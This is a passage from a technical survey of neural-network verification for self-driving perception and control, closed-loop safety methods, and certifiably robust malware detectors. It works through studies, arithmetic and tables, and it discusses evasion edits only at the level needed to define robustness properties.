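Object detectors are harder to verify because they have to locate objects as well as name them. Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, considered this problem for an electronic rear-view mirror with four high-definition cameras. They wanted to use YOLO, a popular family of detectors. Its latest version had 109 convolutional layers (layers that apply small filters across an image), compared with 11 in the networks from the 2021 verification contest. Luo, Ma and Han (2023), in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, still found hardly any verification benchmarks for driving, especially for detection.

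The contest now includes a simplified YOLO. Totals reported by Ladner and colleagues imply that αβ-CROWN proved or found counterexamples to at least 40 of the 72 properties for this network. However, the network's images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. A car needs roughly 27 m to stop from 50 km/h. Through a lens that covers 90 degrees, the view at that distance is 54 m wide, so each pixel covers about a metre and a pedestrian would be less than two pixels tall. With the same lens, a camera 1,920 pixels across would show the pedestrian about 60 pixels tall.

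Researchers have also made progress in verifying how accurately detectors locate objects. A common measure of this accuracy is intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and a verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box is at most one pixel off. The worst case is a predicted box of 8 by 8, which scores 64/100 = 0.64. Interval arithmetic applied one operation at a time would combine the smallest shared area, 64, with the largest total area, 180, and give a lower bound of only 0.36, even though no single box can produce both areas. The runway study *VerifIoU* avoids this by bounding the whole expression at once, but it leaves YOLO and the step that removes duplicate boxes to future work.

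Each network in the contest's distance-estimation set has two parts. The first generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. Each property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. αβ-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary: the distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the proofs cover only pictures the generator can make.

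### Labelling every pixel

Some driving systems use segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The verifier has to bound a separate output for each of the about two million pixels in a high-definition image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that verification contests have included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

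For larger networks, researchers usually accept a statistical guarantee. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) offers high-probability guarantees where exact methods would take too long. Tumlin and colleagues also use sampling for large segmentation networks, though their example is lung X-rays. A guarantee based on samples of random camera noise would not cover a pedestrian in an unusual coat.

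### Planning a path and parking

Cheng and colleagues proved that Audi's network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. This is one of the few proofs about a carmaker's own network.

Audi researchers also took part in a study of automated parking. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on a network that parks a simulated car with 96% success. The network receives 61 lidar distances and some data about the car, over the last second, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and direction. The researchers chose three moments from successful parking attempts and described two dangerous responses for each, such as accelerating hard while turning sharply towards a parked car. According to Marabou's results, the network gives none of these six responses.

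This result is much weaker than it sounds. The inputs appear to have been single recorded moments, since Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work. For a single input, running the network once gives the same answer as a proof. The list of dangerous responses also has gaps. With a vehicle behind the car, the network must not reverse with a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5 or with a throttle of at least 0.75, but reversing at 0.6 is allowed.

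They also added random noise to the lidar distances and checked 1,000 noisy versions at each noise level. In one scenario, the network gave a forbidden response to 11% of the noisy versions. At higher noise levels, it often kept the car still, which would give the driver time to take over. These are useful test results, but they don't prove how the network responds to all noise of a given size.

### A robot car on a Lego road

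In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) describe how hard it can be to get any proof. They built a small robot car that follows a road made of Lego plates. Its network has 234,136 parameters and finds the centre of the path in a 112 by 112 pixel greyscale image. They wanted to prove that the point the network finds moves only slightly when the image changes slightly.

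αβ-CROWN was not suitable for a network that outputs a position without modification. Two older verifiers did not support some of the network's operations, another stopped with an error, and a fourth returned "unknown". The toolbox NNV did produce bounds, but for a change of 0.001 in the rescaled pixel values, they placed the centre of the path anywhere from 9 to 107 across the 112-pixel image. For a change of 0.01, they covered the entire image.

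Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. It may be, but bounds that are too loose could equally explain the result. The researchers also trained a second version of the network, partly to satisfy the desired property. It satisfied the property far more often in tests, but NNV's bounds for it were no tighter.

The size of the network was probably not the main obstacle. The 2026 contest included networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, and seven tools solved all 62 properties for these networks. The networks have at most 800 inputs, and only 2 to 16 of those inputs vary in the robustness properties. The robot car's network has 12,544 inputs, all of which could vary, and it uses operations that many verifiers handle badly.

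| Task | Network verified | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units | Average steering error stays within 0.84 degrees for all blends | 5 of 12 informative cases certified |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Label stays the same under small pixel changes | 0 proved, 36 violated, 9 unsolved |
| Object detection | Simplified YOLO, 52-by-52-pixel images | At least one box still identifies the object | At least 40 of 72 settled |
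| Distance to a vehicle | Up to 68 million parameters, including the image generator | Estimate matches the requested distance | 8 proved, 12 violated, 1 unsolved |
| Segmentation | Under 1 million parameters in contests | Pixel labels stay the same | Mostly statistical guarantees for larger networks |
| Path planning | Last layers of an Audi network | Never far left on a right-hand bend | Proved within recorded limits |
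| Parking | Size not published | Six dangerous responses do not occur | All six excluded, apparently for single inputs |
| Following a Lego road | 234,136 parameters | Centre of the path moves only slightly | Not proved |

### The gap to current driving models

In January 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1, an open driving model with about 10 billion parameters. That is about 70 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the contest, and more than 5,000 times as many as the contest's largest traffic-sign network.

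The gap is wider still because Alpamayo 1 is built from transformers, which are hard to verify even with 76,000 parameters. The transformers in the contest classify pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by only one brightness level. Alpamayo 1 is about 130,000 times larger, takes video from several cameras, and runs many times to produce a single planned path.

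For now, this rules out a proof that such a model behaves safely for any realistic set of camera images, but proofs about parts of a system are still possible. Eramo and colleagues suggested shrinking the network or verifying only the most important part, and the Audi proof used the second approach.

NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 1 as a teacher model that developers can use to train smaller student networks for the car, much as Ghalan and colleagues trained theirs. A student could be small enough to verify, but a proof about it would not apply to the teacher, which may respond differently to the same image. A developer who wants to rely on the proof has to use the student in the car, even if it drives worse than the teacher.

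## From a verified network to a safe vehicle

Even a complete proof about a small driving network would cover only its outputs for single images. Whether the car stays in its lane also depends on the controller, the vehicle and the order in which errors occur. Closed-loop verification is an attempt to prove a property of the whole vehicle, such as "the car never leaves its lane", taking into account that each network output affects the next camera image.

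### Errors that fade and errors that build up

Suppose a car has 0.6 m to spare on each side of its lane. A network estimates the car's distance from the centre, and in each frame the controller moves the car back by a fifth of that estimate. If the true offset is y and the network's error is e, the next offset is

y′ = y − 0.2 × (y + e) = 0.8y − 0.2e.

The car starts in the centre of its lane. A single error of 2.5 m, which would fail any reasonable accuracy test, moves it 0.5 m to one side. If the next estimates are right, the car drifts back to 0.4 m from the centre, then 0.32 m, and never leaves the lane. A lasting error of 0.7 m is worse, because it moves the car 0.14 m in the first frame and a little less in each frame after that, and the car is out of its lane by the ninth. If the 0.7 m error instead switches sides in every frame, the car never strays more than 0.14 m from the centre.

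Safe driving therefore does not require a correct answer on every image. Correct answers would not guarantee safety either if "correct" means within a tolerance of, say, 1 m, because the lasting 0.7 m error would pass in every frame. Even with perfect estimates, a controller that brakes too late would be unsafe. *Testing Between the Test Cases* allowed for the build-up of errors when it converted the spare room in the lane into a limit on average steering error.

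The most direct approach is to verify the whole loop at once, but that requires a model of what the camera records in each position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a trained model that produces observations from the vehicle's state and random numbers. The verifier bounds the observations this model can produce, then the controller's possible commands, then the states the vehicle can reach. The result holds for the model, but Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that it is still in question whether such models are valid substitutes for the real environment.

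The three main approaches avoid images altogether. They replace the camera and the network with a statement about how wrong the estimates can be.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which estimates are acceptable in each state of the vehicle. In the lane example, the car has to be within 0.6 m of the centre after every step, so the error must satisfy

−0.6 ≤ 0.8y − 0.2e ≤ 0.6.

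A car that starts in its lane never leaves it if the network's errors in estimating the car's position stay within bounds that depend on where the car is. When the car is in the centre of the lane, the estimate may be off by up to 3 m either way. When the car is 0.5 m right of centre, the estimate may be at most 1 m too far left but up to 5 m too far right, since an error to the right only makes the car steer back harder. At the right-hand limit, the estimate may be at most 0.6 m too far left.

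*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract by two conditions. The first, correctness, requires that every estimate the contract allows keep the vehicle in a chosen set of safe states. Engineers can prove this with established methods for control systems because the proof doesn't involve the network. The second, conformance, requires that the real network's estimates stay within the contract in all those states and in every environmental condition on a stated list. Network verifiers cannot compare an estimate with the true value, so engineers have to check conformance on data, and the vehicle's safety depends on the assumption that the data missed nothing important.

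Mitra and colleagues describe how engineers can also use contracts to find a safe operational design domain. The engineers start with a wide range of operating conditions and narrow it until both conditions of the contract hold. Researchers have used this method to find safe ranges of daylight and sun angle for automated landing. A related method identifies which sequences of estimates keep the vehicle safe, so it can permit an isolated error but rule out a long run of errors.

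Miao and colleagues tested contracts on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, in which one network detected the vehicle ahead and another detected the lane. They used 45 scenarios, with varied weather and roads, in which the original system had violated a safety requirement. A moving car has only estimates of its true state, so they used the contract in reverse. For each estimate, a further network calculated which true states could have produced it, and the controller responded to the riskiest of them. For example, if an estimated gap of 30 m could be anything from 22 to 35 m, the controller would act as if it were 22 m.

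With this correction, the car stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios, and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues think the other 12 failed because the calculated states did not always include the true one, which is a failure of conformance. All 45 scenarios had gone wrong before, so 12 in 45 is not a failure rate for ordinary driving. The 12 failures suggest that conformance is the weak point of a contract learned from data.

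### Probabilistic abstractions

A contract forbids a dangerous error however rare it is, whereas a probabilistic abstraction uses measured error rates to calculate the chance that the vehicle gets into danger. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies such an abstraction to an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The researchers sorted the headings into three classes and counted the network's answers on 11,108 images.

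| True heading | Images | Estimated as class 0 | Estimated as class 1 | Estimated as class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Class 1 | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Class 2 | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages go into a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model picks an estimate at random, using the percentages in the row for the true heading, then applies the controller's command and moves the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The network's size doesn't affect this calculation, because a small table has replaced the network.

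The network correctly classifies 70% of all the images but only 52% of those in class 2. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference, whereas the Markov model includes the class 2 errors whenever the aircraft is in that state.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of the aircraft's operating conditions, and that these conditions never change. The model also picks a new error at every step, so it can underestimate long runs of errors with a single cause, as the crash calculation by Salay and colleagues did.

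The zero in the table is also doubtful. By the rule of three, an error that never occurred in 2,101 images could still occur in up to one in 700, but a model built directly from the table assigns it zero probability. To allow for sampling error, Păsăreanu and colleagues also experimented with confidence intervals for the final result.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds the uncertainty into the model by replacing each error rate with a range. The model checker then uses the worst rate in every range. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It had access to its own position, but its estimates of the target's position contained random errors. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates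 in each.

They proved with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 69% of the time when it starts about 14 units from the target. In simulation under unchanged conditions, it succeeded every time. Much of the gap comes from the tiles, because the model must allow for every position within a tile. In a separate test, enlarging the tiles from 0.75 to 1 unit reduced the proved success rate from 69.5% to 3.6% for the same agent. A low figure from this method may therefore be due more to a coarse model than to a dangerous vehicle.

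### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives an error bound from past errors, without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. Suppose engineers measure a network's error in 99 separate drives and rank the errors by size. An error from a new drive in the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, from below the smallest to above the largest. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. If the 95th smallest is 19 cm, the new error is at most 19 cm with a probability of 95%.

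In general, with N calibration errors and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the error whose rank is (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent drives in the same conditions meet this requirement, but successive frames of one drive generally do not.

The 95% is also an average over all situations, which *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) calls "marginal" coverage. If one drive in ten is at night, the bound could hold on every daytime drive but only half of the night drives, and the average would still be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

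A proof about a vehicle needs a bound for every step. The simplest method is to add up the failure probabilities. If all the bounds must hold over 20 steps with a probability of 95%, each may fail with a probability of 5% / 20 = 0.25%. The rank for each step is then (N + 1) × 0.9975, rounded up. This rank cannot exceed N, so (N + 1) × 0.0025 must be at least 1, which requires at least 399 drives. With 399 drives, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so one unusually bad drive can determine it. A minute of driving at ten frames a second has 600 steps and would need 11,999 drives.

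Engineers need far fewer drives if they record only the largest error in each one. With 99 such values, there is a 95% probability that the error will stay within the 95th smallest throughout a new drive. But this bound has to cover the hardest moment of the drive, so it is much too loose for the easy parts.

As a compromise, Geng and colleagues divided the vehicle's possible positions into regions, gave each region its own error bound, and shared the 5% failure probability among the regions. They tried this on a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between walls. A network and a filter used 21 lidar distances to estimate the car's position relative to its planned path. The researchers used 1,000 runs to choose nine regions and another 1,000 to calculate the bounds. They then used reachability analysis to calculate, step by step, every state the car could be in if the errors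 stay within their bounds.

They proved with 95% confidence that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. The error bounds held in 97.5% of 2,000 further runs, slightly more often than guaranteed. The analysis took 212.5 hours of computing, mainly because this car always steers fully left or fully right. When the error bounds allow either direction, the analysis has to follow both, and the number of cases grows quickly.

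Geng and colleagues limited the number of cases by merging similar ones. Lowering the limit from 300 cases per step to 100 cut the analysis time to 109.4 hours without changing the proved distance from the wall. A limit of 25 cut the time to 49.3 hours but reduced the proved distance to 8.99 cm.

### From a model car to a public road

The last two studies both use mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Its state is two numbers, position and speed. Peper and colleagues proved that the car reaches the top with a probability of at least 99.9%, but only from starting points such as one at full speed and about four steps from the goal. Geng and colleagues analysed 90 steps starting from the bottom of the hill, which took 256 hours with their tightest bounds.

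Four numbers describe the racing car's state, and the model of the taxiing aircraft uses two. A car at a junction with ten other road users would need four numbers for the position and velocity of each, or 40 in all. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals would give 10⁴⁰ tiles, compared with the 576 and 1,008 that Peper and colleagues used. Contracts and conformal bounds do not need tiles, but the proofs built on them need a model of how everything moves, and there is no reliable formula for predicting what a pedestrian will do next.

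Some studies are closer to road traffic. Mitra and colleagues list one that involves a car and a pedestrian in a city and uses separate error rates for different distances. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) examines a safety filter, a program that restricts a vehicle's actions to safe ones, in simulated encounters with pedestrians. Its method certified a less restrictive filter than standard conformal prediction did, so the vehicle could keep moving in more situations.

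Safety proofs that cover a few seconds also give little assurance about a whole journey. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study a shield that blocks risky commands to a taxiing aircraft. Even if perception is perfect and the shield always leaves some command available, they can prove only that the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk the shield accepts for a single command. If λ is 0.1%, this limit reaches 63% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second.

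### When conditions change

If a car with a perception contract drives into fog, the proof about its controller still holds, but the network may no longer conform to the contract. In the lane example, the network might estimate that a car 0.5 m right of centre is 1 m left of centre. That is an error of 1.5 m, and the contract allows only 1 m, so the car could leave its lane without warning unless a separate monitor detected the problem. The engineers can at least keep the proof and retest only the network in fog.

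A probabilistic abstraction has to be recalculated because its result depends on the old error rates. Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to their agent's estimates of the target. An offset of 2.45 units reduced the agent's success rate from 100% to 50.5%, below the 58% they had proved for the original conditions in that experiment. With an offset of 3 units, it succeeded in 2.5% of runs. As in the lane example, the constant error did not cancel out the way random errors largely did.

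They also developed a check for such changes, which uses runs from the new environment to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the model's ranges. This probability was zero for all ten shifted environments and between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed. But each figure is a median over all the tiles, so the model could be badly wrong in almost half of them. Peper and colleagues also left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 units, the changes a developer would be most likely to overlook, because they could not be certain whether those offsets broke the guarantee.

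A conformal bound is no longer guaranteed to hold with its stated probability when new errors are not exchangeable with the calibration errors. Suppose the calibration errors were spread evenly between 0 and 20 cm, which puts the 95% bound at about 19 cm. If fog doubles every error, the new errors range from 0 to 40 cm, and the 19 cm bound holds only about 48% of the time.

The calibration data matter more here than the training data. Geng and colleagues trained their mountain-car network on images without blur, then calibrated and tested it on blurred ones. The errors were larger in some positions, but the bounds still held in about 95% of the test runs because the calibration runs included the same blur.

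Conditions can also change when the weather and the network stay the same, because a new controller takes the vehicle to different positions, where the camera records different images. Geng and colleagues therefore collected their calibration runs with the controller they meant to verify. Scarbro and colleagues face the same problem because their shield changes the aircraft's path, and with it the images the camera records. Calibration data from the unshielded aircraft may not represent those images, so a developer who adds such a shield may have to recalibrate the network.

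## Proving a malware detector robust to small changes in its features

A malware detector gives a single verdict on a file that does not change in response, so there is no need to prove how its errors develop over time. The hard part is choosing which inputs a proof should cover. The network receives numbers computed from a file, but an attacker edits the file itself, and an edit that looks harmless can change those numbers greatly.

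### From a file to numbers or a picture

A Windows program begins with headers, which record details such as the type of machine it runs on and where its code and data are. It also lists its imports, the functions it uses from other software. A feature extractor turns this information into numbers and adds statistics about the file's bytes. One of these statistics is entropy, which is high when all byte values are about equally common, as in encrypted data.

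A program may import any of many thousands of functions, but a network needs an input of fixed length. The extractor therefore uses a hash function, which assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots. Robinette and colleagues classify 2,091 of the 2,381 features in BODMAS as hashed. Another 34 are discrete (such as the number of imported libraries), 5 are continuous (such as the file's entropy), and 5 are yes-or-no.

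The presence of a debugging section is either 0 or 1, while some features run into the billions, so a single fixed distance would make no sense. Robinette and colleagues let each feature change by a fraction ε of its own range. If rᵢ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature i, the network f is locally robust at a file with features x if

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε × rᵢ for every feature i.

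They also tried versions in which only some features may change and the rest stay fixed.

The image method needs no feature extractor. It converts each byte to a grey pixel, arranges the pixels row by row in a rectangle, and resizes the image to 64 by 64. The robustness property allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 2 or 3 grey levels out of 255.

### 19% or 96% certified

Robinette and colleagues describe their 2024 case study as a novel application of formal verification. They trained three networks on BODMAS: one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer of 4 units and one with a hidden layer of 16 units. Each classified about 99% of the test files correctly. They then picked 100 test files at random and ran two reachability tools, NNV and nnenum, on each. The table shows how many of the 100 files nnenum certified.

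| Features that may change | Change | No hidden layer | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All 2,381 | 0.05% | 61 | 73 | 71 |
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| 39 continuous and discrete | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 34 discrete | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| 5 continuous | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

For the network without a hidden layer, a change of 0.1% left 19 files certified when all features could change and 96 when only 39 could. Much of this gap is simple arithmetic. In such a network, the correct answer's lead over the wrong one is a weighted sum of the features. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i in that sum, the smallest possible lead is

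lead − ε × (r₁|w₁| + r₂|w₂| + …).

Each feature that is allowed to change adds to the amount by which the lead can fall. Suppose the lead is 3, and moving any one feature across its whole range would shift it by 5. If each feature may move by 0.1% of its range, each can reduce the lead by 0.005. The total reduction is about 0.2 with 39 features, which leaves the answer unchanged, but about 11.9 with 2,381 features, which is enough to change it.

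This formula is exact, so for each of the 81 uncertified files, the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the set. NNV's figures for this network were identical. With 16 hidden units and all features changing by 0.1%, NNV certified 27 files and nnenum certified 34, because NNV's approximate methods could not decide some cases. Both tools averaged about a second or less per file.

Only about 43 of the 100 files were malicious. For a harmless file, the proof rules out a false alarm, which is useful but unrelated to evasion. Robinette and colleagues combine the two groups, so their figures do not show how much of the malware is protected. In the 96% result, the four uncertified files could all be malicious, so the certified share of malware could be as low as about 91%. In the 19% result, the certified files could all be harmless.

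### Malware as pictures

For the image method, Robinette and colleagues used Malimg, a collection of 9,339 images of malware from 25 families. It contains no harmless files, and the network classifies each image by family. If the property fails, the network may confuse one family with another, which could mislead an analyst but does not show that malware could pass as harmless.

Robinette and colleagues tried to verify five pictures from each family. When pixels could change by one grey level, nnenum certified between 90% and 94% of the pictures, depending on the network. When they could change by three levels, it certified 82% for the network without a hidden layer and 64% for the largest network. NNV's average time per picture for the largest network rose from 85 seconds at one level to 710 seconds at three, while nnenum's stayed at around 40 seconds. The researchers attribute the larger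 networks' lower figures partly to timeouts and recommend smaller networks for this data.

Results for individual families varied widely around the average. At two grey levels, NNV certified none of the five Autorun.K pictures for any of the networks but all five from Skintrim.N, the family with the fewest training pictures. The networks may have misclassified some of the uncertified pictures before any pixel changed.

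### Newer benchmarks

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the annual verification contest included malware images by 2025. In the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, αβ-CROWN settled every instance. The networks are probably the ones from the case study, since the smallest has about 102,000 parameters, the number needed to connect 4,096 pixels directly to 25 malware families. If so, verifiers are now fast enough for these networks, and the remaining failures are genuine counterexamples.

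Work on features has moved more slowly. Tumlin and colleagues list malware detection among the new uses of NNV3 and mention appended bytes as a change to cover, but their experiments are on other subjects. NNV's *Malware Detection* tutorial explains that some features are easier to change than others.

*A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) offers a larger network and a quite different property to verify. Its extractor records which of the 65,536 possible pairs of neighbouring bytes occur in a file, and the network uses 1,000 of these yes-or-no features. The network has 512 hidden units and about half a million parameters, compared with 38,000 for the largest feature network in the 2024 study. It classifies 96.1% of test files correctly.

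By default, the script that writes the properties picks some byte pairs that are absent from the file and lets the feature for each take any value from 0 to 1. These features can therefore change completely, as they do when an attacker adds bytes to a file. The 2024 study let yes-or-no features change by at most a thousandth of that range.

Users of this benchmark should check its definition of a failure, which excludes some wrong answers. The script accepts a counterexample only if the wrong answer scores at least 0.55, so an altered file that the network rates 52% likely to be benign would get past the detector without violating the property. The script also limits both outputs to between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities, but the network in the published code produces raw scores that a separate step converts. If the ONNX file lacks that step, a wrong answer with a raw score of 4 would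 not count as a violation.

### Impossible files inside the set, real ones outside it

When a verifier lets a yes-or-no feature change by 0.1% of its range, it checks values such as 0.001, which no file can have. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, for which 0.1% is 0.56. If this feature is the number of imported libraries, the verifier checks only fractional changes, so its result does not cover adding even one library. Under the same rule, a feature with a range of 4 billion may change by 4 million. One extreme file in the collection can stretch a range this way and loosen the limit for every other file.

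Features also depend on one another. EMBER, a feature extractor whose code comes with the 2026 benchmark, divides the count of each byte value by the total number of bytes. The resulting 256 shares always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. A set that lets each feature vary independently within its own range therefore includes combinations of values that no file can produce.

An attacker can easily make a large change. If a program has 100,000 bytes, of which 10,000 are zeros, and the attacker appends another 100,000 zeros, the program will usually run exactly as before, because Windows does not execute what comes after the end of the code. But the share of zeros rises from 10% to 55%, and every other share halves. A share can range over at most 1, so a limit of 0.1% of that range allows it to move by at most 0.001. Appending 112 zeros is enough to take the program outside the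 proved set.

When a detector reads a program's bytes as a greyscale image, changing every byte slightly would almost certainly break the program. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal", so a change of one grey level can reverse a decision in the program. If the image is resized, one pixel may combine a hundred bytes, and editing a few of them might barely affect it. But if the attacker makes the file 10% longer, resizing squeezes the old contents together and nearly every pixel changes.

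Attacks on real files suggest that this matters. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, found that even its weakest attacks broke an image-based network. One edits an old header that Windows largely ignores, and another shifts the program's contents to make room for new bytes. Detectors that use extracted features resisted the attacks better. The 2024 study used different networks, so this result does not contradict its proofs, but those proofs do not cover attacks of this kind.

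Including impossible files in the set makes a proof harder to obtain, because the verifier may find a counterexample that no attacker could build, but any proof obtained is still valid. The 19% figure may therefore be too pessimistic about changes of that size. Leaving out real files is more serious, because the proof then does not cover them. The 96% result was obtained with 2,342 features held fixed, including all the hashed ones, so adding even one import will probably put a file outside the proved set.

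### What a realistic property has to respect

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the actual files. They set four conditions for a realistic attack:

- Available transformations: the attacker uses only edits that are possible for this kind of file. Adding code is often possible where removing it would break the program.
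- Preserved semantics: the edited file still does what the original did, which the attacker can check with tests or ensure by adding only code that never runs.
- Plausibility: the file does not look obviously artificial to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the edit survives any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

They also point out that an edit intended to change one feature usually changes others too, which they call side-effect features. In their attack on Android malware detection, they transplanted working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, along with any other code those pieces needed.

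A property can take these conditions into account by starting from the file. Let z be a malicious file, T the set of edits that meet the conditions, and g the feature extractor. The detector f should satisfy

f(g(t(z))) = malicious for every edit t in T.

Verifiers cannot easily analyse g, but an engineer can look for a set of feature lists that includes g(t(z)) for every t in T and then verify the network on that set. All four conditions restrict the attacker, so if the verifier succeeds, the proof is valid even when the defender ignores one of them, such as plausibility. The proof is not valid if T omits an edit the attacker could make.

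The byte-pair features of the 2026 benchmark make it unusually simple to cover one kind of edit, appending bytes. Appending can add pairs to a file but never remove any, so letting every absent pair change from 0 to 1 covers every file an attacker could make this way. The benchmark's script lets only a chosen number of pairs change, picked at random. This can miss some of those files, because appending the bytes A, B, C and D to add the pairs AB and CD also adds BC, which the property may hold fixed.

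A detector that satisfied the full property would flag some harmless programs as malware. A string of 65,537 bytes, about 64 kilobytes, can contain every possible byte pair, so an attacker who appends it to any file sets all 1,000 features to 1. If the network classifies that list as benign, attackers can get any malware past it by appending the same string. If it classifies the list as malicious, it also flags every harmless program that contains all the pairs, as a megabyte of compressed data almost always does. A monotone classifier, whose score cannot fall when features are added, would have the same problem with these features. To make a detector both provable and usable, its designers have to choose features that an attacker cannot set to 1 so easily.

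## Malware detectors designed to be provable

Robinette and colleagues trained ordinary networks and then tried to prove properties of them. Another approach builds the guarantee into the detector's structure, so that the proof takes a few lines and covers every file the detector flags. Monotone classifiers never count harmless-looking content as evidence that a file is safe, so an attacker gains nothing by adding it. Smoothing runs a detector on many altered or partial copies of a file and combines the results by vote, so that a small edit cannot change enough votes to change the outcome.

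### Why adding content cannot help

Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each function a program imports and blocks the program if the total is above zero. A suspicious function has a weight of 4, and each common, harmless function has a weight of −0.5. An attacker who adds eight harmless functions brings the total down to zero and gets the program past the detector. If the detector instead has no negative weights and blocks any total of 3 or more, the program scores at least 4 and is blocked however many functions the attacker adds.

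Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, put this in general form. Write P ⪯ P′ if the attacker's available edits can turn program P into program P′. Let φ be the feature extractor, f the classifier's score and τ the threshold for calling a file malicious. The detector is robust if

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ whenever P ⪯ P′.

Two conditions guarantee that a program scoring at or above the threshold τ will still do so after an attacker edits it. The edits must never lower any feature, so that φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and the score must never fall when a feature rises. Together these give f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). The proof holds for any number and size of such edits, whereas a proof of local robustness covers only changes within a distance ε.

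Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitable features. The simplest choice is a single feature, the detector's own verdict of 0 or 1. No available edit can turn a 1 into a 0, so this feature never falls, and the monotone classifier returns it unchanged. (Their own proof uses the score, which requires a stronger assumption, because a robust detector's score may fall as long as it stays above τ.) In principle, then, designers lose nothing by restricting themselves to monotone classifiers, but the result does not specify which features to use.

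### Why the features matter as much as the classifier

An attacker who adds code to a file can raise or lower its share of zero bytes, but can only raise its number of imported functions. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions. They compared these with the several thousand features of EMBER, which include many proportions that added code can lower.

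They ran eight kinds of attack on 200 malicious Windows files that each detector had recognised. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Ranking score, 40 features | Files that resisted every attack | Ranking score, EMBER | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
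| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

(Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.)

With EMBER's features, the monotone detectors resisted slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones. Monotone training gives no protection if the attacker can lower the features. With the 40 chosen features, no attack got past the monotone detectors, as the proof requires. But no attack got past the ordinary network either, and its ranking score was 21 points higher. By the rule of three, no successes in 200 files puts the success rate of these eight attacks below about 1.5%. The monotone network's advantage is that its guarantee also covers untested additions.

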